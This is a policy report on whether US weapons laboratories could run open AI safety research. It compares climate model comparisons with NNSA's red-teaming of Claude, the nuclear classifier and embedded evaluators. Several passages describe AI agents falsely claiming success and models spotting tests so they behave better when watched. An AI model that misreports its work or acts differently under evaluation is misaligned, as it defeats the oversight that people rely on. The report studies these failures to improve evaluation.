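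Some benefits go only to countries that contribute. Their scientists have more say over the standards and experiments, and researchers all over the world test their models for free. A federal scientist, who spoke to Harvey anonymously for fear of retaliation, said that a model left out of CMIP "would suffer from not being exposed to scrutiny". E3SM got such scrutiny when Mark Zelinka's team at PCMDI included it in their study of the hot CMIP6 models.

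## What AI safety work do the weapons laboratories do now?

Livermore publishes some research on how far people can rely on AI models. NNSA has tested commercial models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a top secret environment. It also helped the AI company Anthropic build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic has published part of that work. However, most of the AI projects Livermore advertises are about speeding up science, manufacturing and the upkeep of the stockpile rather than about safety.

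| Work | Sponsor or partner | Purpose | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore's research on safe and responsible AI | No outside sponsor named | To find out when AI models fail and make them more reliable | Some conference papers |
| Expert attempts to get nuclear secrets from Anthropic's models | NNSA | To learn whether the models could help someone build a weapon | Which models NNSA tested, and when |
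| A filter for nuclear conversations | NNSA and Anthropic | To spot possible misuse | The method and summary results |
| Livermore's projects in the Genesis Mission | Department of Energy | Mostly AI for science | Depends on each project's agreement |

### Reliability research at Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's 2026 overview, *AI at LLNL*, presents AI as support for the NNSA mission. Its list of uses starts with nuclear deterrence and stockpile modernisation, followed by fields such as fusion and materials. The examples include a camera system that inspects 3D-printed parts layer by layer, and a team of AI agents that sets up and troubleshoots programs on supercomputers. The researchers sensibly kept experts involved in the agents' critical decisions, but the project's purpose is to save scientists time.

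Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Data Science Institute has a subject area for safety, called "Safe and Responsible AI". Bhavya Kailkhura, who leads the subject area, wrote his doctoral thesis on making reliable decisions from data that may be corrupted or deliberately deceptive. According to the laboratory's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, he worries that an adversary might attack a model, for instance by slipping bad examples into its training data, or that users might misunderstand how a model works and trust it where it is likely to be wrong.

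Kailkhura's team develops ways to evaluate and stress-test models and to align them with what their users want. It works with specialists in materials, biology and energetics (the study of explosives and propellants), and with universities and companies. The laboratory describes the goal as aligning models with "scientific and national security objectives". A good test for overconfident answers would be useful to a hospital as well as to a weapons designer. But opponents of the weapons program may not consider making AI more dependable for weapons designers to be safety work.

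Some of this research is public. In August 2024 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported that the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, had accepted two papers with Livermore co-authors. Both were about the trustworthiness of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and write answers to questions. The laboratory explained trustworthiness as how a model uses data and makes decisions. This topic has no particular connection with nuclear weapons. Outside researchers can read and critique the papers, but to repeat the experiments they would also need the code and the test questions.

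### Testing Claude for nuclear weapons knowledge

A private company has trouble testing whether its AI model can help someone build a nuclear weapon. Most people who could recognise a dangerous answer hold security clearances and can't tell the company exactly what makes it dangerous. Anthropic therefore turned to NNSA.

Anthropic supplied one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet, to NNSA, whose experts started to "red team" it in April 2024, which means they deliberately tried to make it misbehave. They looked for ways people could misuse it, such as to develop weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a top secret environment. NNSA then moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program due to run until February 2025.

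Anthropic described the partnership in more detail in August 2025 but gave no results from the red-teaming. Outsiders can't tell how often Claude gave a dangerous answer, or whether the newer model was more dangerous than the older one.

### Building the nuclear classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the partners began to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts email. They divided the work so that neither side had to hand over its secrets:

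1. NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Artificial prompts spared Anthropic from giving NNSA its users' real conversations.
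4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the results matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and never flagged a harmless one. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right.

The classifier's only mistakes were to miss some concerning prompts. These misses made up 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) were concerning. If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts would have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of those 80.

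Even a 1 percent false positive rate would matter, because almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose that 100,000 people ask Claude about such subjects and 100 of them want to build a weapon. A classifier with that rate would catch about 95 of the 100, but it would also flag about 1,000 of the others, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

Anthropic did find false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of heavy news from the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending Claude deliberately suspicious prompts and didn't know it was running. Catching them is better evidence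 that the classifier works than its results on artificial prompts, although a careful weapons builder's prompts might be less obvious.

Anthropic published the method and the summary results, and said it would share its approach with other AI companies through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its account doesn't include NNSA's list, the test prompts or the number of real conversations flagged. The list could help someone phrase a question to avoid detection, which is a good reason to keep it private. But the organisations that built the classifier also judged it, and an outside researcher can't repeat the test from what Anthropic published.

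Livermore's part in this is unclear. Anthropic thanks the department's national laboratories for their help without naming any of them.

The future of the partnership is unclear too. Anthropic had hoped to expand its work with the department and cited the classifier among their past projects. Then, on 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a public dispute over the company's AI safeguards (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). A week later, Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) pointed out that the order might affect the nuclear work. NNSA is not known to have said whether it stopped testing Claude. Without the agency, Anthropic could keep running the classifier on its own systems but would have trouble updating the list of warning signs.

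### What NNSA's AI money may pay for

Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, money that NNSA receives for AI research, AI programs or the computers they need "may only be used to support the nuclear security missions". This restriction also applies to later years. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* reproduces the text.

The nuclear classifier would very probably qualify, but a general study of why language models deceive their users probably would not, unless NNSA could tie it to a nuclear purpose.

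The limit doesn't apply to the budgets of other parts of the department, so the Office of Science could still pay Livermore's staff to study AI safety. Under the law, the limit also doesn't stop the laboratories from supporting a lasting national security AI program for a body outside the department, as long as that body pays the full cost, including electricity and other services, and the work doesn't interfere with the laboratory's nuclear mission.

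A civilian AI safety project paid for by the department's Office of Science might not be able to use computers that NNSA had bought with its AI money. The law's exception is for national security programs and for customers outside the department, and the project would be neither. The department could still read the law as allowing this use, since the text doesn't mention such a project.

### Access through the Genesis Mission

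The Department of Energy's largest AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to use AI to speed up research. It is building a platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models. The platform covers open and classified systems, and both NNSA and civilian facilities, according to the department's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*.

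In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects involving 342 institutions. FedScoop reported in *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) that the department showed the Genesis Mission platform in Washington that month, after several delays, and said the project teams would get access to its computers and AI agents. The platform also includes the American Science Cloud, which GovCIO Media describes as a shared service for AI models, scientific datasets and computing across the laboratories.

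Livermore leads 10 Genesis projects and contributes to 19 others. Its list of subjects includes fusion, biology, quantum technology and Earth systems science, but not AI safety. Los Alamos and Sandia lead another 13 projects. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) names fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals as their subjects. A project on materials may still include work on the reliability of its AI models, which a list of subjects would not show.

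An outside team that wins an award signs an agreement with the Department of Energy. The sample documents in the department's *Other Transaction Agreement for Advancing the Genesis Mission* (2026) also provide for a data use agreement and an "AI Bridge" agreement for working with the department's laboratories, including NNSA's. The department revised the main agreement in July.

The *FFDG Prime Contract* for Fermilab, a civilian physics laboratory in Illinois, has a data clause with two versions. One is for open data, and the other lets partners protect data for up to five years, or longer if the department or NNSA agrees, and recognises trade secrets that a company developed at its own expense. A bridge agreement that doesn't use the open version must come with a data use agreement. Livermore's contract may have the same clause, since the wording refers to NNSA, which doesn't oversee Fermilab.

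A university group could therefore study AI safety with a weapons laboratory and publish everything, if it won an award and its partners chose the open terms. Under the protected terms, it might have to wait five years to release its data, and by then the models it had tested would be long out of date. Foreign researchers who wanted to visit would also be subject to the 2025 access law.

### Bills to put AI evaluation in the department

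Two bills in Congress would give the department a much larger part in AI safety. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act* (2026).

| | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | ATOMIC Act |
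|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 29 September 2025 | 27 July 2026 |
| In charge | The Secretary of Energy | NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy |
| Developers covered | Those with a system trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations | Those that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years |
| Main risks | Loss of control, deception, use as a weapon, harm to infrastructure, civil liberties and jobs | Release of sensitive nuclear information, evasion of safeguards, deception, unpredictable behaviour |
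| First report to Congress | Within 360 days | Within one year |
| Length of program | Seven years | Seven years |

The Senate bill would require developers to take part and, if the Secretary asked, to hand over their code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The Secretary would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control. The bill mentions nationalisation as one option.

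Under the Senate bill, the testing is expected to be classified. The independent third-party assessments, which the program would arrange "to the extent feasible", would also be classified. Each developer would get a formal report on its own system, and Congress would get a plan for federal oversight that summarised the results. The bill doesn't require the department to publish any of this. It doesn't mention NNSA or the weapons laboratories, so the Secretary could give the work to a civilian laboratory.

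The House bill is narrower and closer to what NNSA already does with Anthropic. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs's office, says the national laboratories would do the testing and that the bill protects companies' trade secrets. Maloy told the Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government were already evaluating the risks AI poses to highly classified information, including nuclear information. The bill would turn such work into a formal program.

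Neither bill is known to have passed either chamber. The Senate bill went to the commerce committee, and the House bill to the science committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). In March 2026 Sen. Blackburn's office summarised a draft of a wider technology bill that would create a program with the same name as Hawley and Blumenthal's, also in the Energy Department.

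Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their products might threaten humanity's existence. The senators wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

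An executive order of June 2026 gives a related job to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that is not part of NNSA. The order directs officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director is to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who volunteer would then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners.

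The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the same official sets the standard and applies it, and no outsider has the authority to catch mistakes. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that independent research centres with security clearances check the assessments. She suggests several that work for the Defense Department, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, but none of the three weapons laboratories. The same criticism would apply to NNSA if it wrote secret tests under the ATOMIC Act and also judged the results.

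### Why nobody outside can count the projects

The public evidence suggests that the weapons laboratories do much more work on using AI than on making it safe, and that their safety work is largely for national security. This evidence is too limited to compare public and classified safety research, because Livermore's pages on its AI work give no budget or staff numbers for the "Safe and Responsible AI" group, and a classified project may not appear on a public page.

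Tri-Valley CAREs, a local watchdog group critical of the Genesis Mission, says that Livermore works almost entirely for NNSA. But NNSA also pays for unclassified research, so the group's statement doesn't show how much of the AI safety work outsiders can check.

Such work can go undisclosed for months. NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024, and Anthropic announced the tests that November. NNSA could be testing another company's model now without the public knowing.

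## How far does the climate case apply to public AI safety research?

The climate procedure would probably work well for open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, as long as the tests reveal nothing dangerous. It suits the strongest models poorly, because the companies that own them decide who may examine them and what the public may learn. Durack and colleagues credit model comparisons with getting climate modelling groups to let other researchers scrutinise their output and to follow a common experimental design. No leading AI company is known to have made both commitments for its best models, but in 2026 some began to let selected outsiders work on their premises.

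### The two cases compared

| Condition | Climate models | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns them | Mostly public research centres | Companies |
| Why owners contribute | Citations, free testing, a say in the experiments | Public pledges, reputation, help in finding faults |
| Could the results aid misuse? | Hardly ever | Sometimes |
| Who sets the tests | International panels and the modelling groups | Evaluators, within limits agreed with the company |
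| Who may take part | Any group that can run the core experiments, and anyone who wants to analyse the files | Evaluators the company accepts |
| Who pays | Mostly governments, each for its own part | Companies and the evaluators' own funders |

Ownership probably explains most of the other differences. A public climate centre loses little when a rival downloads its simulations, and it gains a citation if the rival publishes. An AI company might lose its lead by sharing its work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Public ownership would remove much of the commercial problem but not the danger of misuse.

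The companies do have reasons to cooperate. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable, and it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a company can leave a voluntary arrangement when the scrutiny becomes uncomfortable. A modelling group that left CMIP would lose citations, free testing and influence over the next phase.

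Evaluators have some freedom in choosing their tests. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of its models. OpenAI still decides which versions they get.

Nobody has settled who should pay for independent evaluation of AI models. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Anthropic announced the plan in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and acknowledged there that no funding system had been settled and that there was no standard for what evaluators should see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, accepts free access to companies' models but takes no payment from them for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In August 2026 METR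 reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, about two thirds of what the Department of Energy spent on earth system modelling in all of fiscal 2025.

### What companies let outside evaluators see

Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

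OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce has described its terms in some detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has done the same in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

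| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company can keep out of print | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
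| May the evaluator reveal that it faced limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise, but he welcomes the choice of partners and thinks OpenAI may have met its commitments under the White House accord.

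An unusual rule in Apollo's terms restricts what it can publish from conversations with staff. For example, if an engineer says that colleagues often ignore warnings from a monitoring system, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

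Two METR publications of 5 November show how such rights work in practice. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories it had announced in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers what kind of evidence was missing.

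METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but said that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't settle that disagreement without the private evidence. In CMIP, by contrast, someone who doubts a published result can download the same simulations and repeat the calculation.

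The closest equivalent to a CMIP phase for private models may be METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved the non-public information it would include. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically. The companies accept a shared procedure, as climate modelling groups do, but outsiders see only METR's account of the evidence.

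### A hypothetical comparison of open-weight models

Researchers can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. METR has published three assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement. The comparison below is an illustration, and all its results are invented.

Suppose researchers want to know how often AI agents claim to have finished a job when they have failed. They choose five open-weight models and 200 small computer programs that need repair. Half of the programs can't be repaired because an essential part is missing. Each model tries every task ten times and reports to an imaginary customer after each attempt. The main result for each model is the share of its 1,000 attempts at impossible tasks in which it falsely reports success.

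| Step | In CMIP | In the AI comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Common task | Quadruple the carbon dioxide | Repair the same 200 programs |
| Fixed settings | The same forcing and a control run | The same instructions, tools, time limit and degree of randomness |
| Recorded outputs | A list of requested variables | Every action, any written reasoning and the final report |
| Shared format | Standard names, units and labels | Standard labels for the model version, task, settings, attempt and outcome |
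| Copies | Data centres in several countries | Archives in several countries |
| Outside analysis | Anyone can study the output | Anyone can study the output and run the models again |

The choice of tasks matters as much as the format. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a method for turning experts' real uses of AI into test scenarios, with 107 examples. It argues that people can't compare evaluations properly unless they know what the scenarios were and how they were chosen. In the program repair test, for instance, a critic might object that real customers seldom ask for the impossible. If the organisers publish their reasons for choosing the tasks, the critic can propose better ones.

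Testing AI models under fixed settings is like running climate models with a common forcing, but it may be unfair to some models because instructions that suit one can confuse another. The organisers could therefore require one run under common settings and let each developer propose settings for a second. CMIP similarly divides its experiments into a small compulsory core and an optional set, but does so to limit the work.

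The archive should hold both the raw records and the scores. Suppose the organisers count 60 false reports in a model's 1,000 attempts, or 6 percent. A second team rereads the records and counts a vague mention of the missing part as disclosure in 20 of those cases, which lowers the figure to 4 percent. Anyone with the records and the original scores can see which 20 cases the teams dispute. Benjamin Santer's critics couldn't make that kind of check in 2008 because they lacked his processed temperatures.

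A university could easily store the entire comparison, including the models. If each of the 10,000 attempts produced a megabyte of text, the text would take up 10 gigabytes, less than a millionth the size of CMIP6. The models are larger, but one with a trillion parameters would take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

The AI comparison would be more open than CMIP in one respect, which would partly address Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues' complaint about black boxes. Researchers with an AI model's weights can change its instructions, examine its internal activity or retrain it, and then repeat the test. But the weights don't reveal what data the developer trained the model on, so researchers might still be unable to find the source of a fault.

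### Where the climate procedure breaks down

Climate scientists have already adapted AMIP for AI models that learn to predict the weather and climate from data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) describes the project, which Koldunov and Lessig proposed in late 2024. Its organisers use CMIP's output formats, partly so that researchers can apply existing tools such as the PCMDI Metrics Package. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that some of the models underestimated past warming. The models' responses also diverged when the sea surface warmed by the same amount everywhere, a test much like FANGIO's. The paper concludes that doing well on the past climate is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be credible.

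AIMIP shows what a comparison of trained models needs, although it is not about AI safety. Its organisers set common limits on training, and researchers can check the results against observations. Neither is generally possible for the language models that worry safety researchers.

The first difficulty is that published tests can end up in training data. A developer may include them deliberately or collect them by accident with the rest of the web. The next model might then identify the missing part of a program because its training data described that program. Climate modellers have a milder version of this problem because they know the temperature record when they adjust their models.

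The organisers could divide the tasks at random and publish only half. If a model reported honestly on 95 percent of the published tasks and 75 percent of the hidden ones, the gap would suggest that it had learned the published tasks. But outsiders can't check hidden tasks, so the organisers would have to publish them after each round and write new ones for the next. The research would be fully open only after each round ended.

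Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation affects how models behave. A simple calculation shows how this could distort a comparison. Assume that a model never lies when it recognises a test and otherwise lies as often as it does in real use:

measured rate = real rate × share of tests it fails to recognise

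| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False reports in real use | 5% | 1% |
| Tests it recognises | 90% | 20% |
| False reports in the comparison | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Model A lies five times as often as model B but gets the better score. Testing both with the same settings and more attempts wouldn't correct this error. The carbon dioxide in a climate model doesn't cause this kind of error, because the model calculates the same way whether or not scientists are going to publish the result.

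CMIP's slow pace is another problem. The first CMIP6 files appeared in May 2018, and the archive opened to CMIP7 models eight years later. METR's list of assessments has nine entries for 2025. An AI comparison on CMIP's timetable would describe models that hardly anyone still used. CMIP's small set of permanent experiments is probably the better precedent, because groups can run them whenever they have a new model. Organisers could also run old open-weight models on each new set of tasks to find out whether a change in scores came from the models or the tasks.

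Open weights don't let outsiders see everything that matters, either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is inadequate. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, before release, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. Comparing downloaded models would miss both the risks from internal use and those that depend on the company's practices.

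Finally, some results shouldn't be public. If a laboratory published a ranking of open-weight models by how much they help with making a pathogen, a terrorist would know which one to download. Climate model comparison has no real equivalent, so its record can't show how a laboratory would decide which safety research to publish and which to keep secret.

### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

People who model AI governance on climate science usually have the IPCC in mind rather than CMIP. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would assess the opportunities and dangers of advanced AI. It cites the IPCC and similar bodies for biodiversity and the ozone layer as possible models. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give a similar task to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and draws lessons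 from how the IPCC reaches agreement.

Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis argue that shared scientific understanding has been a precondition for progress on problems such as climate change. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals, including theirs for a set of complementary reports by different contributors, since states have different priorities and expertise. The reports would involve policymakers, as the IPCC's do, and cover AI's benefits as well as its risks so that more countries take part. Other researchers in the review want national AI safety institutes to produce reports once or twice a year, far more often than the IPCC, which has published six main reports in 37 years.

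The analogy is also open to doubt. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys authors who worry that AI is developing faster than institutions can respond and that countries disagree about its risks. Several would combine features of bodies such as the IPCC and the International Atomic Energy Agency instead of copying one.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal closest to a climate comparison, which came from a workshop of 22 experts. A risk model here is a calculation of how likely some harm is and how bad it would be, such as the yearly damage from cyberattacks that use AI. The proposal is to keep several such models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and compare the results. Suppose three models put the damage at $100 million, $400 million and $2 billion a year, but all rank the same defence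 as the most effective. A government would know what to do first even though it didn't know how large the problem was.

This is a better parallel than a comparison of AI systems. Climate models all describe one planet, so their average can estimate its climate. Averaging the lying rates of five AI systems doesn't estimate the honesty of any of them, because each is a separate system.

The parallel is incomplete even for risk models. Forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well in the past. Jackson and colleagues admit that AI risk modellers mostly can't, because the catastrophes they study haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented. They suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example with trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers.

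Workshop participants also discussed a central body like the IPCC. They warned that governments had put pressure on the IPCC's consensus process, and that AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to play down risks. They described the IPCC as using many independently developed models and then synthesising the results, which conflates the IPCC with CMIP. An AI assessment panel without anything like CMIP would have to reconcile results from different tests, run under different settings and often based on evidence it couldn't see.

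### The case for a weapons laboratory

A weapons laboratory could handle results that a university or small nonprofit could not. If an open-weight model gave useful instructions for making a nuclear weapon, someone with a security clearance would have to assess them and decide what to tell the public. NNSA already does this kind of work on Anthropic's models.

Security matters for less dangerous material as well. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds unreleased models or hidden test questions would be a more attractive target, and weapons laboratories have long experience of protecting secrets from foreign governments. But their public servers are not necessarily safer. Livermore's climate data server went down with the rest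 of ESGF after the 2015 security incident.

Large computers could attract researchers to a laboratory, as free computer time helped attract modelling groups to AMIP. Universities would need these computers most for experiments that retrain large models. The program repair test needs much less computing power. If each of the 10,000 attempts took ten minutes, 70 machines able to run the models would finish them all in about a day.

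The argument about staff has the strongest support in the climate record. Karl Taylor helped write FANGIO's 1989 paper and, while working at PCMDI, a history of CMIP published in 2025. Standards and archives need people who remember why their predecessors made a decision. OpenAI's first outside assessments, by comparison, last weeks or months.

These advantages matter more for secret work than for public work. A comparison with open tasks, records and results has little need for cleared staff or guarded rooms, except to screen out dangerous findings. Civilian laboratories such as Argonne and Oak Ridge also have large computers and permanent staff. A weapons laboratory may therefore be most useful as a specialist partner that checks the few dangerous results while another institution runs the public comparison. The climate case provides no evidence on whether this arrangement would work.

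### The case against it

Livermore never had to weigh the value of publishing a climate simulation against the risk of helping someone build a weapon. AI safety researchers face that kind of choice more often. A method for getting past a model's safeguards can help developers repair them, but it can also help criminals misuse the model. A laboratory that is badly harmed by leaks and seldom by excessive caution has a strong incentive to withhold results when it is unsure whether to publish them. PCMDI's record of openness is weak evidence of how Livermore would handle such results.

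Access for foreigners would also matter more than it did for climate models. Important open-weight models come from China, whose citizens are covered by the 2025 access ban. Chinese developers could still send comments and corrections from home, as Chinese climate groups can. But they might reasonably suspect that a nuclear weapons agency was studying their models for more than honesty. Climate modellers had little reason to fear this, because their simulations had no obvious military use.

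The sponsor's politics could affect which models the laboratory tests. If an order like President Trump's ban on Anthropic's technology applied to research, a federal laboratory might have to leave a leading developer's models out of a comparison for reasons unrelated to science. A civilian federal laboratory would have the same problem.

Independence is harder to secure as well. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought the same organisation shouldn't provide services to AI developers and later audit them. NNSA both helped Anthropic build its nuclear filter and judged how well it worked. The laboratories also use AI to speed up their own research, so they have an interest in better models. PCMDI had a similar conflict when it evaluated E3SM, but its scientists still published an unflattering result.

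### How well do the safeguards work?

PCMDI's civilian sponsor protected it from weapons priorities but not from the government's wider priorities, as the proposed cuts to BER showed. A civilian sponsor would be close to legally necessary for AI safety research, because NNSA may spend its AI money only on nuclear security. Several sponsors, preferably in more than one country, would protect the research better than one. The climate network ESGF had such sponsors, which is one reason it survived Livermore's withdrawal.

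The record also supports outside control of the agenda. Livermore could not have turned CMIP to its own purposes, because a new project needed the backing of at least eight modelling groups. AI researchers shouldn't copy that rule exactly, because it gives the owners of the models a large say in how others test them. This does little harm among public research centres, but companies could use it to block an embarrassing test. A panel for AI might consult developers about errors and settings but leave the final choice of tests to independent researchers from several countries.

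Evidence on publication rights is mixed. Livermore's scientists published findings that were awkward for E3SM and for a cabinet nominee. But their papers needed the laboratory's review, Santer's data needed NNSA's approval, and in 2025 the laboratory reportedly had to reword its public communications about climate. No known case shows what would happen if PCMDI wanted to publish something Livermore considered dangerous.

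An agreement for AI safety should therefore go further than the customs that PCMDI relied on. It could start from the terms that METR and Anthropic announced in October 2026. Under similar terms, the host could withhold only material in categories fixed in advance, and the researchers could say what kind of material was missing and whether they thought the host was right to withhold it. The agreement could also set a deadline for the review and allow an appeal to someone outside the laboratory. Jackson and colleagues report support for tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the main findings and trusted technical bodies get the sensitive details. A second group could then check a secret result, though the public would have to trust both groups.

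The climate case most strongly supports keeping copies outside the host's control, because the CMIP6 files outlasted Livermore's server. The climate archive's weaknesses were its split index and the files that seem to have existed at only one site. An AI archive is small enough to copy in full, so each site could hold the index, the scoring software and the models as well as the results. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, the copies would preserve only the model's past answers, and nobody outside the company could rerun the test if it withdrew the model.
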